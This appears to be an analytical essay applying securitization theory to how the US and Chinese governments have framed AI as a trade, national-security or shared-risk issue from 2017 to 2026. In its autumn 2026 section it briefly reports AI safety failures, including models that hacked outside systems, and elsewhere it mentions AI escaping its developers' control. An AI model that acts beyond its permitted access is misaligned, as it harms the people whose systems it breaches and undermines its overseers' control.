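# How framing AI as an economic or security issue shapes prospects for cooperation between the United States and China

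## How an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in the United States and China. Both governments can present AI as a source of trade and growth, as a matter of national security, or as a danger that all countries share. Political scientists call this framing, which means presenting an issue so that certain problems, causes and remedies stand out. A government that describes AI chiefly as a rival's weapon will look for ways to keep it from the rival, while one that describes it as a hazard like a pandemic has some reason to ask the rival for help. Scholars dispute whether such descriptions change what governments do or only justify interests they would pursue anyway, and the prospects for common rules on AI depend partly on the answer.

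Securitization theory is the best-developed account of how describing an issue can change policy. In this theory, an issue is securitized when an actor presents it as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, and an audience accepts that claim. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver began the theory in the late 1980s, and *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gave it its standard form. The three are known as the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked together at a research institute.

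### Saying "security" as an act

Securitization theory grew out of a debate about what should count as a security issue. Stephen Walt, a scholar in the traditional, military-focused school, defined security studies as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force". *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) quotes this definition as the view that newer approaches had to displace. During the 1980s, critics wanted to add the environment, welfare and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that if everything that harms people counts as a security problem, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and people approach each added issue as they would military defence.

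Wæver examined what happens when someone in authority calls a danger a security problem, rather than asking which dangers really are security problems. Philosophers of language call an utterance that performs an action a "speech act". For example, a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Wæver treats calling something a security problem as the same kind of act, like placing a bet or naming a ship. A minister who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block it.

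The danger therefore need not be military, or even real. One of the cases that open the review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka is that George W. Bush convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Officials also do not always treat a large danger as a security issue. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, finds it puzzling that Western states gave terrorism such a prominent place on their security agendas when climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life. A flood drowns people whatever officials call it, but the theory is about why officials treat some dangers as emergencies and handle others through the ordinary budget.

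### From a claim to exceptional measures

In the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, Prime Minister Tony Blair and his government were the securitizing actor, the one who declares that something is in danger and needs protection. The thing to be protected is called the referent object. It is usually a state, but it can be an economy, a culture or humanity.

The next element is the threat, which must bear on survival. Wæver asks whether the development could undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A state that has lost its independence cannot decide anything else, so a security claim takes priority over other issues. In 2003 the threat was Iraq's supposed arsenal. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs, and the exceptional measures are the steps they would otherwise refuse. In the Iraq case the measure was war, and in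 others it has been secrecy, censorship or emergency powers. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), adds the conditions that help or hinder the claim, such as the speaker's standing, and the "functional actors" who influence the outcome without making the claim themselves. In the case of AI, a chip manufacturer would be a functional actor.

A speaker who does all this has made a securitizing move, but securitization succeeds only when the audience accepts the move. For Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, the move must resonate enough to make emergency measures justifiable, whether or not the government then takes them. Critics have complained ever since that nobody knows how to measure resonance. One proposal, from a study of trafficking in Central Asia, was to treat a change in policy as the sign of resonance, but policies change by degrees and the proposal includes no threshold for how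 much change is enough.

There can also be several audiences with different powers. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka use the term "enabling audience" for the one that can empower the actor. In their summary of Paul Roe's work on the Iraq decision, Blair never won the moral support of the British public but did obtain the formal agreement of Parliament, which let the war go ahead.

Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, sees a deeper tension between the claim that calling something a security issue is enough to make it one and the claim that the audience must agree. Most later scholars have taken the view that the audience decides. This view is more useful for comparing governments because it allows for cases in which someone presents an issue as a matter of security and the audience rejects the claim.

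Persuading others that a threat exists also does not guarantee that the resulting policy will succeed. Vuori gives the example of the US war on terror. After 2001, allies, competitors and even some enemies of the United States adopted the American description of the threat, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of American power.

### Desecuritization, and why Wæver preferred it

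Wæver argued for "less security, more politics!", contrary to the common view that more security is better. Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary bargaining and regulation. He favored this partly because the elites who gain special rights from a security claim also decide when it applies, so rulers can use it to take control of an issue and shut out opponents.

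Wæver also doubted that environmental damage should be treated as a security issue. Security thinking grew out of war, which is a contest of wills, and it leads officials to look for an enemy and hand the problem to the state. But people mostly damage the environment without meaning to, and a defence ministry cannot deter them.

Treating an issue as a matter of security can also do harm between states. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the Copenhagen School, explains this through the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less secure.

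According to Wæver, officials can decline to speak of the issue as security, choose responses that do not set off security dilemmas, or return the issue to normal politics. The second option lets states go on treating the issue as a threat, which probably makes it the easiest for states that distrust each other. Wæver had in mind Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy of détente toward the communist East.

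Desecuritization can also do harm. Lene Hansen, a Danish scholar, sorted earlier studies of it into types, including "silencing", in which people who may well be in danger lose the means to say so in public. Governments may also pursue it for advantage. Vuori argues that China has worked to keep the Cold War confrontation desecuritized since it ended, partly to stay off the security agendas of other major powers. A government that asks its rival to stop talking about security may be offering to cooperate, or it may want to catch up without interference.

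### When the thing in danger is larger than a state

The early theory dealt mostly with states and nations. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain that states easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to defend all humanity has trouble finding an audience. They added the concept of macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state and, in the widest case, is humanity. Their four candidates were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror.

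The Cold War's inclusion on that list shows that macrosecuritization need not bring global cooperation. Each bloc claimed to defend a way of life that was good for everyone, and these claims pulled local conflicts around the world into one confrontation. Buzan and Wæver distinguish four kinds of universal claim. The first is that an ideology offers the best life for all people, and the second is that one group has superior rights; both set people against each other. The third is that the existing international order must be defended, for example against pirates, and this can bring rival states together against a third party. The fourth is that humanity or the planet faces a physical danger, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, and here there may be no human enemy.

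Most states have laws that tell officials what they may do once the government declares a national emergency. Hardly anything comparable exists for a global emergency, even when the claim that humanity is under threat is widely accepted. Vuori observes that declarations of climate emergency mostly register how serious the problem is. Those who speak for humanity also tend to hide whose interests they serve, which gives a suspicious rival reason to doubt them. The political scientist Nathan Sears later used the concept to build a theory of why states fail to act on threats to humanity.

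### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Security talk also has a milder form, the language of risk. Around 2010, several writers argued that risk had become the new security because governments were making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at merely possible dangers. Corry (2012) replied in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* that the politics of risk follows its own logic. In *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2023) used a version of this distinction between security and risk to compare how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for climate change. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) adapted it to American statements on AI.

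Officials can treat an issue as a threat, a risk or a matter of ordinary politics, and a river that sometimes floods illustrates the difference. In threat-based security talk, they name an enemy or an outside danger that will destroy something people value, and they ask for exceptional measures, such as putting the army in charge of the dykes and making the plans secret. In risk-based security talk, they describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precaution and regulation, so engineers calculate the probability of a flood and build the dykes somewhat higher than the calculation requires. In ordinary politics, flood protection is one of many claims on the budget, and the council weighs the height of the dykes against the cost of a school.

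Mees and Surian (2023), in *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens*, list signs that an issue is being treated as a security threat or as a security risk. Threat-based treatment uses words such as "urgent", "survival" and "emergency", and involves soldiers, police and surveillance. Risk-based treatment uses words such as "probability", "resilience" and "precaution", and involves risk scientists, insurers and statistical models. From 19 Dutch policy documents and interviews with seven policymakers and experts, they found signs of risk-based treatment for water but not for heat or drought. The result for water is unsurprising, since the Netherlands has a special law, fund and commissioner for flood protection.

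These categories overlap in practice. Rhinard and colleagues found risk-based securitization expressed in the language of business as usual. Scholars also disagree about whether risk talk is securitization at all. Corry treats it as something separate. Thomas Diez and colleagues, whom Mees and Surian follow, place threat and risk on a single scale and expect that climate risks may bring "a less extreme but permanent or indefinite state of emergency". Risk talk may therefore do harm even when it is calm.

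Naming threats makes cooperation harder than managing risks does, mainly because it identifies an enemy. A government cannot easily join a policy that defines it as the danger, but it can help measure the probability of harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that risk management permits more lasting and cooperative responses to AI than naming threats does. This is plausible, but their evidence is 25 texts from American officials, experts and media, which cannot show what governments would have done if AI had been described differently.

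### Objections and replies

A theory built on speeches may miss most of what security agencies do. Didier Bigo, the leading figure of what some call the Paris School, studied European police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. He argued that their daily routines make migration a security matter, because the same people handle it alongside terrorism and drug trafficking. Thierry Balzacq made a similar case about the databases that European Union agencies share. Tugba Basaran found that states had created waiting zones inside airports through ordinary laws, so an analyst who looks only for emergency decrees will miss them.

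Copenhagen School scholars reply that analysts need the speech act to identify what counts as security, and can then follow routines and their effects as far as they like. Many case studies now combine the two approaches, and AI is well suited to this. A licensing office can go on refusing exports for years after a president has softened his tone, so an analyst who read only the speeches would wrongly report desecuritization.

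The theory is also difficult to apply to China, because people who cannot refuse a claim do not seem to accept it in any meaningful sense. Most applications have been to democracies, but one of Wæver's own main cases was communist Eastern Europe, where the audience that mattered was the ruling elite. In earlier crises there, a new leader called for order and won the elite's support. In 1989, Wæver writes, nobody wanted to take the central position from which to make that call, and the regimes collapsed from within.

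Vuori argues that one-party governments need legitimacy too, and that security talk can serve to put an issue on the agenda, justify past or future acts, maintain control, or deter opponents. China's bureaucracies have their own interests, which can conflict with the leadership's policy, so officials are an audience with at least some power to delay it. Other scholars, including Ciută and Wilkinson, doubt that security follows the same logic everywhere.

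One of Vuori's results still counts in favour of applying the theory to China. Vuori searched Chinese leaders' statements, military doctrine and diplomacy for the argument that nuclear weapons physically threaten humanity, and did not find it, although China officially favours abolishing them. This result suggests that the method does not lead researchers to find securitization in every case, which would make it worthless.

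Outsiders can seldom observe whether the Chinese elite accepts a claim that an issue threatens security, so they infer acceptance from the measures that follow. It is then circular to explain the measures by that acceptance. Outsiders can partly avoid this problem when they study dealings between governments, because foreign governments are also an audience for such claims and often respond in public.

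Scholars disagree about whether securitization can ever be morally right. Rita Floyd, a security scholar, argues that desecuritization is not necessarily the better choice, and in 2011 she proposed three conditions for a just securitization. There must be an objective threat to survival, the referent object must deserve protection because it serves human well-being, and the response must be appropriate to the threat. An essay on climate security at E-International Relations quotes Floyd as saying that an objective threat exists "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". *Transformative securitization*, a study of Danish and Norwegian responses to COVID-19, climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, found that security claims sometimes widen democratic politics, especially on climate.

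Defenders of the original approach answer that an analyst who certifies threats as real is taking part in the political contest. They would rather show that calling something a security issue is a choice, and hold the people who make that choice responsible. Floyd's first condition is indeed hard to apply to AI, because people disagree about the size of the danger. The condition on the response is more useful, because even someone who accepts that the danger is real can ask whether shutting out a rival reduces it.

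### The three framings of AI

The national-security framing presents AI as decisive for one state's safety or power against its rivals. The state is the referent object, and the language is typically threat-based. The shared-risk framing presents AI as a danger to all countries, whoever builds it. Saying that AI could end humanity is an attempt at macrosecuritization, while asking for testing and safety margins is risk-based language. A single document may do both. The trade framing presents AI as a matter of growth, markets and commercial advantage. It mostly belongs to ordinary politics, where governments bargain and accept trade-offs.

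Framing AI as an economic issue does not necessarily lead to cooperation. The framing can present two countries as trading partners that both profit from exchange, so each judges a deal by what it gets. It can also present them as rivals for the leading position in an industry, in which case each cares about who gets more.

Suppose an agreement on chip sales would bring the United States a gain of 10 units and China a gain of 15. A US government that counts only its own gain would sign it. One that subtracts some fraction *k* of China's gain would value the agreement at 10 − 15*k* and refuse it if *k* were greater than two thirds. The agreement can therefore fail even if nobody mentions an enemy or an emergency. This way of counting gains can easily lead to the national-security framing, because an official who believes that an industrial lead today will produce military power later will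 count every commercial loss as a loss of safety.

### One AI model under each description

Every row below concerns the same hypothetical AI model, which reads a program's code and finds flaws that an attacker could use to break in. A defender could use the same findings to repair the program.

| Framing | How an official might describe the model | Policies that come naturally |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, joint gains | A service that makes software safer and cheaper to maintain for every buyer | Sales across borders; common technical standards; mutual recognition of test certificates |
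| Trade, rivalry | A leading product in an industry that another country wants to capture | Subsidies for domestic developers; government purchasing from home suppliers; barriers to foreign competitors |
| National security | A way for a rival to break into the power grid, and for our own agencies to break into the rival's | Export controls on the model and on the chips that run it; vetting of staff; keeping some flaws secret for intelligence use |
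| Shared risk | A tool that criminals, or an AI system out of control, could turn on any country | Prompt reporting of flaws to whoever maintains the software; joint testing before release; a channel for reporting incidents |

The descriptions conflict most directly over what to do with a flaw once the model has found it. An official who thinks in terms of national security sees an unreported flaw in a program the rival uses as an asset. But both countries run much of the same software, so an official who thinks in terms of shared risk believes that leaving the flaw unreported exposes hospitals at home to attack.

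Other policies fit more than one row. A government might restrict access to the model to hold back a rival, to protect a company's market, or to keep it from criminals everywhere, so the restriction alone does not reveal the framing. It helps to ask who is shut out, and whether the government would let the rival's hospitals and banks use the model to repair their own systems. The national-security row still allows some agreements. Even two governments that regard each other as enemies would both want a hotline if each feared mistaking a criminal's attack for the other's.

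## How the US government has described AI, 2019 to 2026

American presidents of both parties have described AI as a source of wealth and national power, often in the same sentence. Since 2019 they have differed mainly in how openly they name a rival and in whether they see AI rules as a protection or a handicap.

### From leadership to dominance

In February 2019, Donald Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the first major order on AI. Its opening sentence lists economic growth first and security second, and Trump then called continued American leadership "of paramount importance" to both. He therefore wanted to protect the lead itself. Most of the order was research policy. He told federal agencies to prioritize AI research and to keep critical technology from competitors and adversaries, though he named no country.

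In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Its *Interim Report* (November 2019) uses much starker language than Trump's: "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." The commissioners believed that the United States could lose its place as the leading innovator and, with it, its military superiority. They named China as "our most serious strategic competitor", and also feared that other states and non-state groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure, spread disinformation or wage war.

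Their proposals were milder than their description of the threat. They asked for research money, faster military adoption of AI, training, protection of American technology and more international cooperation on AI. They admitted that American and Chinese researchers were so dependent on each other that it would be hard to decide where to cut ties, and they wanted any protective measures to preserve free inquiry.

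The commission's final report, in March 2021, was blunter. The Washington Times (2021) quoted its demand that "we must win the AI competition". But Klein, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, quoted another passage saying that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". The commissioners had made what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move, but they asked mostly for larger budgets.

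President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described danger from both the technology itself and its misuse, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. It required the developers of the largest models to report how they trained them and how the models performed in tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers routinely do similar reporting. Although the order was the most regulatory of these documents, its reporting rule relied on a security power. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

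A year later Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and counterintelligence officers to protect American laboratories from foreign spies. Both steps treat AI as an asset in a rivalry. But he also gave a government institute the job of testing new models for dangerous abilities. The rules that accompanied the memorandum forbade agencies to take humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a restriction that protects everyone, including China.

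When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's 2023 order. Three days later he made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes.

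In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opened with the claim that America was "in a race to achieve global dominance". Its three parts covered faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The White House promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and cited Vance's speech as the reason. So by then officials presented both foreign competitors and regulation at home as threats to American dominance.

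Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, gives a Chinese view of this history. Xiao, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that American officials first saw AI as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition, and finally as a national security priority. This sequence is too neat, because the commissioners already described AI in all three ways in one 2019 report. But Xiao's account does show how people in China received the American wording. According to Xiao, they widely believe that American security talk hides an intention to hold back their country's development.

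In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025) instead locates the change in whether officials expected the AI race to have a winner. He argues that Biden's officials thought a country could lead the race but not necessarily win it. In a race with no visible end, it makes sense to keep an advantage while also working on dangers that both countries face. Trump's officials, in his account, believed there would be a winner, in which case safeguards matter only so far as they affect who wins.

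Werbach also observes that wanting to win the AI race made Trump's officials more willing in some respects to do business with China, because they wanted the whole world to use American chips and models. Belief in a race can therefore support either banning sales or promoting them, and US policy on chip exports later did each at different times.

### Counting threats and risks

These readings rest on quotations, which anyone can choose to suit an argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to be more systematic. In their 25 texts, where CNN and *The New York Times* represented the media, they marked passages with 30 codes, or labels, such as "threat", "adversary" or "regulation". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

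The clearest contrast is between the national security commission's report and Biden's 2023 order. The code "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in Biden's order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. A 2020 briefing for Congress on AI and national security had a much higher share of "militarization" codings than either, at 43.7%.

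The counts of codes that occur together are perhaps more informative. Across all 25 texts, "regulation" occurred in the same passage as "risk" 66 times, "threat" 7 times and "adversary" once. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, so its frequency alone does not explain a gap of more than nine to one. This pattern fits the distinction between threat-based and risk-based security talk fairly well.

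Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for the differences between documents. The first is the institution's job, as a body that Congress creates to study defence will write about defence. The second is the president's party, since most threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and risk-based texts were more common under Biden. They call the second explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the federal government's use of AI leaned toward risk-based language.

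Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells very probably coded the commission's *Final Report* (2021) but dated it to 2019 and cited the *Interim Report*, which bears on this choice. They count 696 references to China. The *Interim Report* has 96 pages, so it would need more than seven references per page on average, but "China" occurs only six times in its table of contents and first nine pages together. The *Final Report* has 751 pages and could easily contain 696 references.

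If so, the percentages are still usable, but the date has to change. The commission delivered its final report about six weeks after Biden took office, so the report would no longer be a clear example of threat language from the Trump years. That would weaken the explanation based on party and make the one based on institution more plausible.

The study has other limits. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose government texts that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the results cannot show how often officials spoke of AI without raising any of these subjects. (Two of the 25 texts, one of them a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security language.) Comparing one commission with one presidential order also provides little evidence about the government as a whole. The corpus ends in 2024, before the change that Werbach describes.

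### Security as an argument against rules at home

In American debates about AI, politicians and companies have often used security language to argue for fewer government powers, although securitization theory suggests that such language will expand them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. The moratorium did not become law. That December, Trump tried again with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In it he wrote that leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" and accused Biden of an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

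Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, does not dispute that AI raises real security problems, but challenges the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could. Abiri argues that this belief is true only if the lead a country gains by dropping rules lasts, the rules substantially slow development, and the faster country ends up safer.

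Abiri challenges the first assumption with figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that gives up a permanent safeguard for an advantage that can shrink so quickly has made a poor trade. The figures are good evidence that leads are hard to keep, but they cover only test scores in one period. A lead of a few months might still matter a great deal if AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors.

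The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, but acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. A rule that delays a product by eight weeks may matter more to AI developers, who release new models every few months, than to a car maker that has years to redesign an engine to meet an emissions standard.

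On the third assumption, Abiri orders the dangers by when they will arrive: first cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation, then help with biological weapons for people who could not otherwise build them, and finally the loss of control over AI systems more capable than people. An unregulated domestic developer can cause any of these harms without a foreign government's involvement. A race gives both countries a reason to skip precautions, so deregulation creates a security dilemma just as an arms buildup does.

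Companies have encouraged this use of security language. OpenAI, in its advice to the government on the Action Plan, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies would save money under lighter rules, so their claims need careful checking, though they may still be true.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that an arms race does not by itself force a country to lower its standards. Its example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr developed methods for deciding how much risk from nuclear technology a society should accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk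 that people accept in daily life.

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now invoke a race with China to set their own limits, which are looser than those for nuclear power and were not settled by public debate as those were. The nuclear precedent is helpful but imperfect, because the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to build warheads and missiles, and delaying a civilian power station did not set the United States back in that race. With AI, the model a regulator would delay is often the same one a developer is racing to build.

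### The case that a lead is itself a safety measure

Many officials who wanted safeguards also wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI, and saw no contradiction between the two. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) recalled that at the 2023 London summit on AI safety she had called for AI that serves the public interest. To achieve this, she wrote, it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI". The commissioners had argued in 2019 that the country could not shape international norms for AI unless it led in using it. They pointed to China's use of AI for repression, which they expected other authoritarian governments to copy.

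The argument goes roughly as follows. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does. Whoever builds it first will have more influence over how others use it, and more time to stop and test. A democracy is more likely to use these advantages well. So a country that falls behind because of its own regulations loses control over the danger without reducing it.

Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and need *d* months to test and repair a new model. If *d* is smaller than *L*, they can do the work and still release first. If *d* is larger, they must either skip some of it or accept second place. A longer lead therefore allows more time for safety work, but this helps only if developers use the time that way. A government that removes the tests to protect *L* keeps its lead but gains no safety from it, at least as far as the argument about testing goes.

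The administration made this trade in practice in June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order responds mainly to fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, but the final version reduced this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order ties the defence of government networks to the protection of intellectual property and American leadership. Trump's officials had therefore accepted that the government should examine dangerous models before release, and were willing to allow about a month for it.

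The case for the lead has two weaknesses that its supporters seldom address. The rival can speed up too, in which case *L* does not grow no matter how many safeguards the leader drops. The lead also offers much less protection against an American system that escapes its developer's control than against what a rival or a criminal would do with AI.

### Autumn 2026: a new name and a voluntary accord

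By September 2026 the second weakness had appeared in practice. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the most alarming series of AI safety failures to date, including OpenAI models that had hacked outside systems. Trump at first dismissed the larger fear that AI might destroy humanity, calling it a "hoax" on September 14 (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

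Two weeks later, on September 29, he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so only the name changes (Inside the Suits, *The government stops saying AI*, 2026). The order sets no deadline, and agencies have been slow to switch. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some still used the old term, although Trump had called people who did so "the enemy".

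The new name may make it harder for officials to warn about the hypothetical system that researchers and companies call "superintelligence", which would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field and which many of them fear. Under the order, the same word also covers a program that sorts a federal agency's mail. Lene Hansen calls desecuritization "silencing" when it leaves people unable to name a danger. That may be the effect here, though Trump probably chose the word because he liked how it sounded. He told reporters in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

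On the same day as the renaming, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, in Basu's account, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has argued for slower development, said it was only "a start".

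The accord describes AI differently from the Action Plan. Its audits and internal controls belong to risk-based language, and they address dangers from the signatories' own products, so justifying them doesn't require a foreign enemy. In early December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, so the accord had at least begun to produce some ordinary precautions.

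But in October Trump announced that a security official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, would lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes its work as coordinating federal policy and dealing with industry and public groups, which any civilian department could do. If Didier Bigo is right that routines matter more than speeches, the choice of leader could be important. Intelligence officers spend their careers on foreign adversaries, and they may well bring the same habits to AI. It is too early to tell from the task force's work whether they will.

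Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

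Trump still treats AI as a national security issue. He rejected strong regulation, put an intelligence chief in charge and kept export controls on advanced chips, so this is not desecuritization. Nor does he frame AI as a shared risk, because he judges each safeguard by how it affects the gap between the United States and China.

Trump's autumn statements are better understood as several framings of AI, each for a different purpose. He spoke to the companies about risk and to foreign governments mostly about trade and freedom from rules. When he weighed the drawbacks of safeguards, he spoke about China. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because someone can consistently think that the risk of extinction from AI is a hoax, that AI systems need auditors, and that China must not get ahead.

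The main change since the Action Plan is that the White House now publicly accepts that American AI can be dangerous in American hands. This gives it a reason to want safeguards even where it has no rival. Trump's condition about China also matters for cooperation, because a safeguard that slowed both countries equally would meet it, but one that bound only American companies might easily fail to.

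## How the Chinese government has described AI, 2017 to 2026

Chinese leaders have also described AI as a source of growth, a matter of national security and a danger to everyone, but they vary the description more by audience than American presidents do. They mostly tell foreign governments that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should stretch the definition of national security to cover it. They tell officials and companies at home that China must itself master the technology and keep it under political control.

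### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made AI a national priority. The standard English translation is DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). In the plan's opening pages, the State Council first called AI "a new focus of international competition" and told officials to seize the initiative and protect national security. It next called AI "a new engine of economic development", then promised better schools, hospitals and courts. It also said AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" early enough to help maintain social stability. It discussed risks such as lost jobs and violations of privacy only after these points.

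The plan therefore contains all three framings of AI. It also presents AI as a tool for keeping order at home, which American presidents have not done. Most of the rest is industrial policy. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's "primary AI innovation center". According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), the industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target, though officials may have counted more generously than the planners did.

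Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, recalls that Western observers quickly linked the plan to China's policy of merging civilian and military research, and feared that AI would speed up the country's rearmament. They had reason to worry, because the plan calls for "civil-military integration". The plan was meant largely to spur Chinese officials to act, but it also gave Americans evidence of a threat.

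### What Beijing means by security

In 2014 President Xi Jinping introduced the "overall national security" concept, which extends security beyond territory and armies to the economy, culture, society, technology and other areas. Its foundation is political security, which in practice means the continued rule of the Communist Party. Bartley notes that the list has grown to include the polar regions and the deep sea, and that some observers call the result the "securitisation of everything".

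The concept makes it harder to apply securitization theory to China. If nearly every policy field is permanently a security field, the label no longer marks an emergency, which was Wæver's objection to widening the meaning of "security". A Chinese official who calls AI a security matter therefore tells us less than an American official who does the same, and the measures that follow matter more than the label.

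Chinese officials usually pair security with development, in the phrase "development and security". They hold that the two support each other, so a government should plan for both together. As early as 2017, the State Council asked officials to develop AI "vigorously" while preventing its risks. In this view control is supposed to protect growth, whereas a common argument in Washington is that domestic rules threaten the US lead. The phrase leaves unclear which goal takes priority when the two conflict. This ambiguity probably suits the leadership, since Beijing can stress growth one year and control the next without admitting that its position has changed.

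### Security talk as mobilization

The best-known application of the theory to Chinese AI policy is *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng (2021). Zeng examined official discourse and argued that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public.

The Chinese government uses security language differently from Tony Blair in 2003, who needed Parliament's permission for a war. It hardly needs permission to promote AI, but it does need other people's effort and money. Cities have to find land and tax breaks for AI firms, companies have to invest before there is a market, and the public has to tolerate surveillance cameras. Telling them that the nation's safety depends on AI is a way to get them all to prioritize it.

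*Can China become the AI superpower?* (Horton and Zeng, 2021), an interview for the British think tank Chatham House, discusses more than 20 cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing, that wrote their own AI policies after 2017. These cities offered companies tax reductions and schemes for entrepreneurs. To win over the public, the government publicized cases in which police used AI to predict how a missing child might look five years later, and it rarely acknowledged the harm to privacy. Zeng observed that people who worried about their data were worried about companies, not the state.

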